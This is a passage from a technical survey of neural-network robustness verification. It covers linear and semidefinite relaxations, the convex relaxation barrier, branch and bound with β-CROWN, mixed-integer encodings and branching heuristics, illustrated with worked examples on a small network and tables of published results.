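The linear program can give a tighter bound than CROWN because it effectively finds the best lower slopes. Xu and colleagues point out that α-CROWN with optimal slopes gives the same bound as the linear program if both use the same l and u for every neuron. But α-CROWN can also tighten l and u as it runs, and so give a tighter bound than a linear program built from their starting values. The bounds on later neurons depend on the slopes of earlier ones, so gradient ascent can improve them along with the margin. A linear program has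 to take l and u as fixed numbers, because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* reports that the α,β-CROWN entry used no linear programming solver to tighten its bounds, because gradient ascent can give tighter bounds than a typical linear program. Gradient ascent can also be ten to a hundred times faster than solving the linear program.

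### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 researchers had proposed many relaxations of this kind, each giving somewhat tighter bounds than the last. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied how tight these bounds could get in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They showed that the existing linear relaxation methods fit into one framework, which relaxes each nonlinear layer separately. The framework includes methods that solve the dual problem, a reformulation in which every candidate solution gives a valid lower bound. They proved that the primal and dual versions have the same best possible bound. For ReLU networks, this bound is the optimal value of the triangle linear program when every neuron has the tightest l and u that the same relaxation can provide.

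Computing this best bound takes two linear programs for every hidden neuron, plus one for each rival class. The experiments that computed it ran on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and used more than 22 years of processor time.

One experiment on handwritten digits measured robust error, the share of test images that a network misclassifies or that have a counterexample within ε. Attacks therefore give a lower limit on robust error, and proofs give an upper limit. The results below are for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The exact solver had an hour per problem, and the table shows a range where it ran out of time.

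| Training method | ε | Attack (lower limit) | Exact solver | Best linear program (upper limit) | Greedy method (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On relaxation bounds | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained on attacked images, the best linear program improved on the greedy method by about 10 percentage points. But it proved only 38.4% of the images robust, while the exact solver proved at least 65.6% robust. More than a quarter of the test images were therefore robust images that no method in the framework could prove robust. On the last network, the linear program came within three points of the exact answer because training had already minimised a bound of this type.

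A second experiment compared radii on ten images from each of two datasets. On handwritten digits, for networks trained normally or on attacked images, the smallest change that produced a successful attack was 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the relaxations could certify. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times. These ratios may overstate the gap because an attack can miss closer counterexamples, a weakness that the comparison with the exact solver does not have.

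α-CROWN does not cross the barrier, even though it can beat a linear program. It beats programs whose l and u came from a cheaper method. Salman and colleagues used the tightest l and u available from the triangle relaxation, and α-CROWN cannot improve on those, since each of its own bounds is at best the solution of the same kind of program.

### Bounds that get past the barrier

Salman and colleagues trace part of the looseness to the way the relaxation treats the pre-activations in a layer. It gives each one its own interval and ignores how they vary together. The small network shows how much this can cost. Write z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2,

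h1 + h2 = (z1 + z2)/2 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2

The first term is x1. Separate intervals allow |z1| and |z2| to both be 2, so the second term can be as large as 2, which gives the earlier bound of x1 + 2. But over the square, |z1| + |z2| never exceeds 2, so the second term is at most 1. Then h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1, and the margin is at least 1.5 − x1, which is at least 0.5. This is the true minimum margin, and the verdict is ROBUST.

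The inequality h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 involves two neurons, so a relaxation that handles neurons separately cannot produce it. The verifiers kPoly and PRIMA compute constraints on small groups of neurons. This requires much more computation, because a layer contains far more groups than neurons, and finding the constraints for a group takes much more work than bounding one neuron with two lines.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, reduce the computation by using joint constraints for only a few neurons and ordinary lines for the rest. They pick these neurons using the heuristics that branch and bound uses to decide where to split, because those heuristics already identify the neurons whose relaxation loosens the bounds most. They added the method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on fully connected networks for handwritten digits.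 It solved 49% more robustness problems than standard Marabou and cut the running time by 17%.

A relaxation can also pass the barrier one neuron at a time if it relates each neuron's output to its inputs, rather than only to their weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops this idea. In the small network, x1 is at most 1, so h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding these gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which again proves the network robust. On standard test networks, the paper's fast version of the method outperformed the strongest possible algorithm within the barrier.

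The same idea helps with the network y + ReLU(x − y) from the previous section, which computes max(x, y) on [0, 1]. The triangle relaxation lowers the upper bound from 2 to 1.5, still above the true maximum of 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that adding the inequality ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y gives the exact maximum. The network has only one unstable neuron, so grouping unstable neurons does not help. The relaxation has to relate that neuron to y, which reaches the output without passing through an unstable ReLU.

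### Semidefinite bounds for Euclidean regions

The largest recent gains are for a different input region, the ball of all inputs within Euclidean distance ρ of the reference input. In this region one pixel can change a lot only if the others change little. CROWN and α-CROWN can minimise the final linear function over this ball exactly, but they build the lines for each ReLU on a separate interval, as if the region were a box. The corners of the smallest box around the ball in n dimensions are √n times ρ from its centre, or about 55ρ for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values.

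Semidefinite programming can represent the ball more accurately. It adds a matrix of variables that stand for products of pairs of neurons, and requires the matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. The bounds are often much tighter, but the computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *SDP-CROWN* that even the best solvers cannot handle networks with more than about 10,000 neurons.

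SDP-CROWN uses the semidefinite relaxation only to tighten the linear bounds. It can keep the slopes that α-CROWN chooses and recompute the constant term, so that the bound only has to hold on the ball, not the whole box. This adds one parameter per layer. For the function −ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) on a disc of radius 1, the standard lower bound is −x1/2 − x2/2 − 1, whose minimum over the disc is about −1.707. SDP-CROWN raises the constant from −1 to about −0.707, which raises the minimum to about −1.414, the function's true minimum on the disc.

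The difference can be large on real networks. Chiu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons on 200 images, at ρ = 8/255. α-CROWN certified 2.5% of the images, and adding branch and bound raised this to only 5%. SDP-CROWN certified 63.5%, and an attack showed that no method could exceed 72.5%. A full semidefinite program certified more images where it was feasible. On the smallest network it certified 53%, against 32.5% for SDP-CROWN, but took about 18 minutes per image instead of 2.5 seconds.

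These networks were trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small, which limits how much they can magnify a change in the input. SDP-CROWN is much looser on networks without this training. Each weight matrix stretches and rotates the ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in a larger ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tilted shape and adapts the slopes to it. On five handwritten-digit and CIFAR-10 networks without the special training, the paper reports gains in verified accuracy of 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods.

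None of these results shows a similar gain for the box-shaped regions of the running example. Much of SDP-CROWN's advantage comes from not having to enclose a ball-shaped input region in a box, and intervals already describe a box exactly at the input.

### Can a convex relaxation ever be complete?

Semidefinite and related relaxations are exact in some special cases. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) studies networks with one hidden layer in which each unstable neuron shares inputs with at most one other unstable neuron. It proves that a relaxation based on sums of squared polynomials is exact for pairs that meet a further algebraic condition.

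For general networks, Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that no such guarantee is possible. The strongest relaxation that handles one layer at a time uses the smallest convex set containing every combination of inputs and outputs the layer can produce. Their example network takes two inputs in [−1, 1], and its first hidden layer has outputs u1 and u2. The reachable pairs (u1, u2) fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two thin spikes along the axes reaching (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is never less than 1 on this set. But any convex set that contains the ends of both spikes also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the function is 0. The relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of at most 0, and scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

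Relaxing several layers together does not remove the problem. Mao and colleagues show that relaxing any fixed fraction of the layers together, short of the whole network, is inexact for some network. Adding layers that pass their values on unchanged is enough to separate the two parts of the example. Only a relaxation of the entire network is always exact, and computing it is as hard as solving the original verification problem. Mao and colleagues verified all their proofs in Lean, a computer proof checker.

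They call this the universal convex barrier and conclude that a complete verifier can use convex relaxations only as a component, for instance inside branch and bound. Tighter relaxations can still reduce the number of subproblems there. In the worst case, branch and bound with the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation needs no more subproblems than with a single-neuron relaxation, and in one family of networks it needs exponentially fewer than with DeepPoly.

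## How does branch and bound settle what one bound cannot?

At ε = 1, linear bounds that treat each neuron separately show only that the small network's margin over B is at least −0.5, while the true minimum is 0.5. Tighter relaxations can close this gap, but only one that covers the whole network at once is exact for every network. Branch and bound divides the problem into smaller ones, where the same bounding method gives tighter results, and keeps dividing only those that are still undecided. Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published the method in 1960 for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers.

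### The algorithm and its stopping rules

The verifier keeps a queue of subproblems, which at first holds only the original problem:

```
queue ← [the whole problem]
while queue is not empty:
    if the time or memory budget has run out:
        return UNKNOWN
    remove a subproblem P from queue
    L ← lower bound on the margin over P
    if L > 0:
        discard P
    else:
        x ← a candidate input
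        if x is in the input region and its margin is ≤ 0:
            return NONROBUST, with x
        split P into P1 and P2
        add P1 and P2 to queue
return ROBUST
```

The bounding step minimises a simplified version of the margin, and the input where this minimum occurs is a natural candidate for a counterexample. *BaBSR*, described in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), solves a linear program for each subproblem and then runs the real network on the solution.

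For the small network at ε = 1.5, the linear bound is 2.5 − 3ε = −2, and it reaches this minimum where x1 = 1.5. At the input (1.5, 0), the network scores A at 4 and B at 4.5, so the verifier returns NONROBUST after a single subproblem. At ε = 1, the same step gives the input (1, 0), where the margin is positive (0.5), so the search must continue.

A counterexample anywhere in the region is enough for a NONROBUST verdict, even if it lies outside the current subproblem. The pseudocode in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* therefore searches the whole region each time it processes a subproblem. Verifiers can also run separate attacks to find candidate counterexamples.

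The budget is usually a time limit, but the algorithm in *Beta-CROWN* also stops when the list of undecided subproblems reaches a maximum length, or when the lower and upper bounds on the smallest margin are nearly equal. If zero still lies between the two bounds, the verdict is UNKNOWN. Even then, the lowest bound among the undecided subproblems is a valid lower bound for the whole region.

When there are several rival classes, a verifier can run a separate search for each. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) instead add layers to the network that compute the smallest margin over all rivals, so one search is enough. In the small network, only B needs a search.

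### Why an empty queue proves robustness

The proof relies on the fact that, at every stage, each input in the region belongs to at least one subproblem that is either in the queue or already discarded. This is true at the start because the queue holds the whole region. Discarding a subproblem keeps it true because the subproblem's inputs move from the queue to the discarded group. Splitting a subproblem also keeps it true, as long as the parts together contain every input of the original.

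When the queue is empty, every input in the region belongs to a discarded subproblem. The verifier discards a subproblem only if its margin has a positive lower bound, so the margin is positive at every input. Therefore m\* > 0 and the network is robust.

The argument holds only if the bounds are sound and the splits leave nothing out. *FocusBranch* (2026), which deals with attackers who can change only a limited number of pixels, states the second condition as a requirement that the original must be safe if all the parts are safe. The parts may overlap. For example, when a verifier splits a neuron into the cases z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0, inputs with z = 0 belong to both.

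Bunel and colleagues present a more general form of the algorithm that finds the minimum margin. It records the smallest margin found so far and discards any subproblem whose lower bound exceeds that value. To get a verdict, they start the recorded value at zero. This saves work because the verifier can discard a subproblem as soon as its lower bound is positive, without finding its exact minimum margin.

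### Splitting a ReLU

The first kind of split divides the problem in two at an unstable neuron, with the neuron's pre-activation at most 0 in one subproblem and at least 0 in the other. The neuron is linear in each subproblem, so it no longer needs a relaxation.

Suppose the verifier splits h1 first in the small network at ε = 1. When x1 + x2 ≤ 0, h1 is 0 and only h2 needs its upper line, (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. The margin is then at least 1.5 − (x1 − x2)/2, which is never below 0.5 on the square. When x1 + x2 ≥ 0, h1 equals x1 + x2, and the lower bound is still −0.5, reached at the input (1, 1). The real margin there is 0.5, so that input is not a counterexample, and the verifier splits h2 as well.

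| Subproblem | Lower bound on the margin | Lowest value | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole square | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 | split h1 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 1.5 − (x1 − x2)/2 | 0.5 | discard |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2 | −0.5 | split h2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 | discard |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x1 | 0.5 | discard |

The queue is now empty, so the verdict is ROBUST. The subproblems form a tree with five nodes, in which each split gives a parent two children. If the budget had allowed only the first three nodes, the verdict would have been UNKNOWN.

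### Splitting the input region

The second kind of split cuts the input region into smaller boxes. Each box gives narrower intervals for the pre-activations, so the upper lines fit the ReLUs more closely.

Suppose the verifier halves the range of x1. In the lower half, where x1 is between −1 and 0, both pre-activations are in [−2, 1]. The upper line for each neuron is (z + 2)/3, and adding the two gives h1 + h2 ≤ (2x1 + 4)/3. The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 4/3, or about 1.17. The upper half is still undecided, so the verifier halves it too.

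| Range of x1 | Range of each pre-activation | Lowest value of the bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 | −0.5 | split |
| −1 to 0 | −2 to 1 | 1.17 | discard |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | −0.17 | split |
| 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 1.5 | 0.7 | discard |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 2 | 0.1 | discard |

This tree also has five nodes. Both neurons are still unstable in every box, but the relaxation is now tight enough. Halving x2 first would have worked less well, leaving both halves at −0.17.

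The two kinds of split behave differently as the true margin approaches zero. At ε = 1.2 the smallest margin is 0.1. ReLU splitting still needs five nodes, because the bound on each of its final subproblems is exactly 2.5 − 2ε. Input splitting along x1 needs eleven nodes, because the box next to x1 = 1.2 has to be very thin before its bound turns positive.

ReLU splitting also must eventually end, because a network has finitely many neurons to fix. Input splitting has no fixed limit on the number of boxes, but its bounds approach the true minimum as the boxes shrink, so repeatedly halving the range of every input eventually decides any case where the smallest margin is not exactly zero.

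### Earlier solvers as branch and bound

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) first showed that several existing complete solvers were special cases of branch and bound, and Bunel and colleagues extended the work. They describe a solver as three choices: which subproblem to take next, how to split it, and how to bound it.

Reluplex, a solver from 2017, assigns a value to every neuron, even if some values break the network's rules, and then repairs the violations one at a time. If it has to repair the same ReLU too often, it branches by splitting that ReLU into its two phases. Its relaxation replaces the triangle relaxation's sloped upper line with the constant limit h ≤ u. For the small network at ε = 1, this gives a bound of −1.5, the same as interval arithmetic on the margin. Planet, another early solver, also splits ReLUs but uses the triangle relaxation,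 which gives −0.5. ReluVal splits the input region, and its successor Neurify splits ReLUs.

This view of the solvers let Bunel and colleagues combine parts from different ones and test each part separately. One test set had 188 properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Their best method, which splits inputs, solved 98.40% of the properties within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.26% within two hours.

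Much of this improvement came from estimating which input was best to halve and from recomputing the limits on every neuron for each new subproblem. The resulting bounds took far longer to compute, with their best method spending 1.81 seconds on each subproblem and Planet only 1.5 milliseconds, but they greatly reduced the number of subproblems. Input splitting was not the main reason for the improvement, since two simpler versions of the method, one splitting inputs and the other ReLUs, performed about equally well when both used linear programs for their bounds.

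### When each kind of split works well

Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. It is easy to implement because each subproblem is a smaller box, and the smaller box tightens the bounds in every layer. It also never produces an empty subproblem, whereas ReLU splitting can do so when two choices contradict each other. Networks that control physical systems often have few inputs. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which verifies such systems, describes two input-splitting rules from Bunel and colleagues. One halves the widest input range, and the other estimates how much each possible cut would improve the bound.

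Images have too many inputs for input splitting. A handwritten digit in the standard format has 784 pixels. If all the weights into a neuron have the same size, halving one pixel's range narrows the neuron's interval by about 0.06%. Halving every pixel's range once would create 2^784 boxes, a number with 237 digits. Zhang and colleagues, who study the order in which verifiers should explore the tree, give this exponential growth as the reason input splitting is impractical here. A ReLU split removes a neuron's entire relaxation error at once, regardless of the number of inputs.

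The experiments by Bunel and colleagues on digit classifiers support this, with some qualifications. They first tested each method on easy problems with a 100-second limit. The best input-splitting method solved some, but far fewer than a standard mixed-integer solver. BaBSR, which splits ReLUs, did better than that solver, but four other ReLU-splitting methods solved none. One of those four recomputed every neuron's bounds with linear programs, which took too long on a network of this size. BaBSR used loose bounds that were quick to compute and a quick estimate of which ReLU to split.

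Having few inputs doesn't guarantee that input splitting will work either. The two input-splitting methods did worst on a set of artificial networks with 5 to 25 inputs and strongly correlated neurons within each layer.

### What happens when every ReLU is fixed

A network with N unstable neurons has at most 2^N combinations of phases, which Swisa and Katz (2025) call activation patterns in *Learning to Split*. Fixing the pattern determines whether each neuron outputs 0 or its pre-activation, so the margin and the conditions on the pre-activations are linear in the input. Finding the smallest margin for that pattern is then a linear program with no relaxation.

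For the small network at ε = 1 there are four patterns:

| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | Margin over B | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2.5 − x1 + x2 | 0.5 |
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x1 | 0.5 |

In exact arithmetic, solving this linear program always settles the subproblem. If no input fits the pattern, or if the smallest margin is positive, the verifier discards the subproblem. If the smallest margin is zero or negative, the network itself has that margin at the solution, so the solution is a counterexample. Branch and bound with ReLU splits is therefore complete: there are finitely many patterns, so a verifier with enough time always reaches ROBUST or NONROBUST.

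*Beta-CROWN* notes that real runs mostly finish or time out before every unstable neuron is fixed. The tree for the small network ended with three subproblems instead of four because the branch with x1 + x2 ≤ 0 had a positive bound while h2 was still unstable. One split can also fix several neurons. In an example by Swisa and Katz, x1 ranges over [−1, 1] and x2 over [0, 1], and two neurons have pre-activations 2x1 and x1 − x2. If the first is at most 0, then x1 is too, and so is the second. Splitting the second neuron first can leave the first undecided, so splits are worth choosing carefully.

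### Bounds that ignore the split

The argument for completeness requires the verifier to use the conditions it has added, such as x1 + x2 ≤ 0. A linear program can include them directly, but CROWN's backward pass cannot. It can set the neuron's output to 0 in one branch and to z in the other, but it then minimises the resulting linear function over the whole input box, including inputs outside the branch.

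The small network doesn't show this weakness, because its lowest points happen to satisfy the conditions. Suppose instead that the margin on the square [−1, 1]² is

2 − (2x1 + x2) + 3 ReLU(x1 + x2)

The smallest margin is 1, at (1, −1), so the network is robust. Splitting its only ReLU gives two branches. In the branch with x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the margin is 2 − (2x1 + x2), whose minimum over the whole square is −1, at (1, 1), an input outside the branch. In the branch with x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the margin is 2 + x1 + 2x2, which also falls to −1 if the bound ignores the branch condition. Both bounds are then negative, and no ReLU is left to split.

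(α-CROWN could prove this network robust before any split, by giving the lower line a slope of 0.5. Once the ReLU is fixed, there is no slope left to adjust.)

Stopping rules have to allow for this. The pseudocode from Ren and colleagues returns "false" when every neuron is fixed and the bound is still negative. This is correct if the final bound is exact, but with a bound that ignores the split conditions, the same rule would wrongly label the network above nonrobust.

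### β-CROWN

*Beta-CROWN* solves this problem by adding each split condition to the bound through a multiplier, β. The subproblem above needs the minimum of −(2x1 + x2) on [−1, 1]² given that x1 + x2 ≤ 0. For any β ≥ 0, the term β(x1 + x2) is zero or negative at every input that meets the condition. Adding it can only lower the function there, so for those inputs

−(2x1 + x2) ≥ −(2x1 + x2) + β(x1 + x2) = (β − 2)x1 + (β − 1)x2

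The right-hand side is an ordinary linear function, and its minimum over the square is −|β − 2| − |β − 1|:

| β | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | −3 |
| 0.5 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 |

At β = 0 the condition has no effect and the result is the plain CROWN bound. At β = 1 the bound is −1, which is exact because the function equals −1 at (1, −1) and that input meets the condition. The margin in this branch is therefore at least 2 − 1 = 1. In the other branch the condition has the opposite sign, so the method subtracts β(x1 + x2). Setting β = 1 again gives a margin of at least 1, so the verifier can discard both branches.

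In a deeper network, every split neuron has its own β. The backward pass adds the β term when it reaches that neuron's layer and carries it back to the input with the other terms. Gradient ascent adjusts all the α and β values together to raise the bound. Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any point. With the best values, the bound equals the one from the linear program that includes the split conditions, if both use the same limits on the neurons.

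The multipliers also make it possible to detect contradictory splits. Suppose one neuron has pre-activation x1 + x2 and another has x1 + x2 − 1, and a subproblem requires the first to be at most 0 and the second at least 0. No input satisfies both conditions. If both have the same multiplier β, the added terms are β(x1 + x2) and β(1 − x1 − x2), which sum to β. The bound therefore rises without limit as β grows, and the verifier discards the empty subproblem as soon as the bound is positive. A bound that ignores the conditions could stay negative on such a subproblem indefinitely. Xu and colleagues had earlier used CROWN-type bounds inside branch and bound, but they needed a separate linear programming solver to detect these contradictions and guarantee completeness.

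*Beta-CROWN* proves that the method is sound and complete. It is sound because every bound is sound. It is complete because, once all the unstable neurons in a subproblem are fixed, the bound is a concave function of the β values, so it has no local peaks below the highest one. Gradient ascent with a suitable step size therefore reaches the best bound, which is the exact minimum for that subproblem.

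### What faster bounds achieved

In 2021, the first experiments with β-CROWN used three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 robustness problems for each network and a one-hour limit per problem. The table gives the average time and the share of problems that timed out.

| Network | BaBSR with linear programs | Xu and colleagues | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,368 s, 36% | 695 s, 17% | 118 s, 3% |
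| Wide | 2,871 s, 49% | 496 s, 9% | 78 s, 2% |
| Deep | 2,751 s, 39% | 106 s, 1% | 5.7 s, 0% |

The times for the older methods are those their developers reported, so hardware differences account for part of the gap. BaBSR ran on CPUs, while β-CROWN handled a thousand or more subproblems at once on a GPU.

On the Base network, β-CROWN examined about 208,000 subproblems per problem on average, and BaBSR about 1,000. β-CROWN was still about twenty times faster overall because it processed each one much faster. It computed the limits on most neurons only once, at the start, and afterwards updated only those of the neurons it split. This made each bound looser but let the verifier get through many more subproblems.

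Branch and bound also raised certified accuracy, even when it stopped before deciding every image. For one digit classifier trained on attacked images, plain linear bounds certified 1.0% of 200 test images at ε = 0.3. A semidefinite method certified 43.4% but took more than 20 hours per image, and the multi-neuron verifier PRIMA certified 44.5%. Using branch and bound, β-CROWN certified 70.5% in an average of 21 seconds per image. Attacks showed that no method could certify more than 76.5%, so β-CROWN left at most 6% of the images undecided.

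Each bound in these runs was still subject to the convex relaxation barrier, but the verifier got past it by splitting the problem into enough parts. Splitting worked better in some cases than in others. On one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, β-CROWN certified 46.5% of the images and attacks showed that at most 65.0% could be robust, which left 18.5% undecided.

In 2021, *Beta-CROWN* described all such verifiers as limited to networks far smaller than those used for ImageNet. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, reports that in practice branch and bound can handle networks of up to about 100,000 neurons within several minutes, and only if they were trained to be easy to certify.

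### The mixed-integer encoding

A verifier can also reach a complete answer by passing the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe each unstable ReLU exactly, using a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For a neuron with pre-activation z in [l, u] and output h, the conditions are:

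- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third conditions force h to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. These are the two phases of the ReLU. The rest of the network is linear, so the result is a mixed-integer linear program, meaning a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Its minimum is exactly m\*.

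Optimisers solve such programs by branch and bound, first letting each a take any value between 0 and 1. The last two conditions then allow the largest h when a = (z − l)/(u − l), which gives h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). This is the upper line from the triangle relaxation, so the first bound for the small network at ε = 1 is again −0.5. One solution that gives this bound is the input (1, 0), with h1 = h2 = 1.5 and both a variables at 0.75. Since a must be 0 or 1, the optimiser picks one of the neurons and solves the problem with a = 0 and with a = 1, which is the same as splitting that ReLU. It can also add extra inequalities, called cuts, to tighten the relaxation.

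The limits l and u strongly affect how long verification takes. Tjeng and colleagues first compute them by interval arithmetic, then use slower linear programs only for neurons whose phase is still uncertain. On a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, the average time per image was 3.5 seconds. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the average rose to more than an hour.

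With this method they computed the exact robustness of that classifier at ε = 0.1, the first such result for a classifier of handwritten digits with box-shaped regions. The classifier misclassified, or had a counterexample for, 4.38% of the test images and was provably robust on all the others, so no image was left UNKNOWN. On average about 121 of its ReLUs were unstable per image, which allows more than 10^36 activation patterns. Yet for at least half of the images, the optimiser settled the question before the first split. This classifier's training had favoured tight bounds. A network with the same layout, trained on attacked images instead, had about 546 unstable ReLUs per image and took almost forty times as long, and 3% of its images remained undecided after 20 minutes each.

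Neither general-purpose optimisers nor specialised verifiers are best on every problem. In the tests by Bunel and colleagues, BaBSR solved more problems than a mixed-integer solver on two digit classifiers. The solver was slightly ahead on the hardest problems for the smaller classifier, and it did best on the artificial networks with strongly correlated neurons. The two approaches can also work together. In the β-CROWN experiments on some small fully connected networks, most of the time budget went to mixed-integer programs that tightened the limits on individual neurons, and splitting began only afterwards.

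## How do verifiers keep the number of subproblems small?

Branch and bound settled the small network at ε = 1 with five subproblems, but on one CIFAR-10 network β-CROWN examined an average of about 208,000 per problem. The tree can double in size with each level of splits, so discarding a subproblem near the root saves far more work than discarding one lower down. Verifier developers therefore look for splits that raise the bounds quickly, constraints that raise them without splitting, and ways to skip subproblems that would stay undecided.

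### Estimating what a split will gain

The ideal split leads to the smallest tree, but finding it would take longer than the verification itself. BaBSR, the ReLU-splitting method from the previous section, estimates how much each split would raise the bound. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* that BaBSR solves a faster substitute for the relaxation, using each neuron's limits l and u and the constants in the network's layers.

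BaBSR scores each neuron by the expected gain from splitting it, then splits the neuron with the highest score. Most of this gain comes from removing the neuron's upper line. At z = 0 this line is too high by −lu/(u − l), and the resulting error in the margin is that height times the size of the neuron's coefficient. With a coefficient of −1, a neuron with limits [−2, 2] scores 1, while one with limits [−0.1, 2] scores about 0.1.

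In the small network at ε = 1, both neurons score 1, so splitting either one should raise the bound from −0.5 to 0.5. Splitting h1 does this in the branch where h1 is 0. In the other branch, the slope of h1 rises from 1/2 to 1. The score does not include this change, which cancels the gain and leaves the bound at −0.5.

### Testing splits before making them

Filtered smart branching (FSB), the standard choice in α,β-CROWN, uses BaBSR scores only to make a shortlist. It then tests each split on the list by computing actual bounds for the two resulting subproblems, and keeps the split with the best result. On the small network, this test would give the bound of −0.5, which the score did not reflect.

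Davis and colleagues extend the test to two levels of splits. Their lookahead method takes 10 or 15 candidates from a quick ranking, tries each one, splits a second neuron in each branch, and scores the candidate by the results after the second split. Candidates score higher when both branches make progress. In the Marabou version, a split that makes *a* neurons stable in one branch and *b* in the other scores *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1), so stabilizing five neurons in each branch scores about 2.3, compared with about 0.8 for nine in one and one in the other. Because these trials are slow, the verifier uses lookahead only near the top of the tree and then returns to a faster rule.

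In α,β-CROWN, on six image benchmarks, lookahead cut the average time for problems that needed branch and bound by 15% to 24% compared with FSB, but it solved only two more of them, 413 instead of 411. The results in Marabou varied more. For one set of properties defined by activation patterns, lookahead solved 47 problems and BaBSR alone solved 30. On a digit classifier with four hidden layers, adding lookahead to Marabou's own splitting rule reduced the number solved from 298 to 295. Because lookahead adds computation, it saves time mainly on hard problems. It cut the time for one hard problem from 538 seconds to 66, but increased the time for an easy one from 0.22 seconds to 2.48.

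Swisa and Katz use reinforcement learning to choose splits when there are many queries about the same network. Their program receives each unstable neuron's bounds and its scores under existing rules, then picks a neuron to split and the phase to explore first. When the search below that choice finishes, the program receives a penalty equal to the number of splits made there divided by 2^k − 1, the most that k unstable neurons could require. Learning from scratch took too much computation, so the program first imitates the existing rules and then learns by trial and error. Training took about two hours and used about 5% of the problems.

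They tested it in Marabou on the ACAS Xu networks. The table shows the results for 2,970 robustness problems on one of these networks, with a time limit of one hour per problem.

| Splitting rule | How it chooses a neuron | Timeouts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | trained program | 122 | 328 s |
| Polarity | limits most evenly balanced around zero | 144 | 349 s |
| BaBSR | highest estimated gain | 176 | 377 s |
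| Pseudo-Impact | largest effect in earlier splits | 563 | 750 s |

The learned rule reduced average time by 5.88% compared with Polarity and 56.20% compared with Pseudo-Impact, but it needed slightly more solver iterations than Polarity. The ACAS Xu networks are small, and Swisa and Katz leave open whether a learned rule would carry over to other networks.

### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that holds for the real network but not everywhere in the relaxation. Adding it removes part of the relaxation, so the smallest margin over what remains cannot fall.

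For the small network at ε = 1, the inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 2 from the section on linear bounds is a cut. It excludes the point that gave the bound of −0.5 and raises the bound to 0.5, so the verifier returns ROBUST without splitting.

GCP-CROWN, published in 2022, adds cuts to bound propagation using multipliers, much as β-CROWN adds split conditions. For any β ≥ 0, the term β(h1 + h2 − 2) is zero or negative on the real network. Adding it to the margin therefore gives a valid lower bound:

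2.5 − h1 − h2 + β(h1 + h2 − 2) = 2.5 − 2β − (1 − β)(h1 + h2)

The backward pass then bounds the right-hand side with the usual lines:

| β | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 |

At β = 1 the hidden neurons cancel and the bound is exact.

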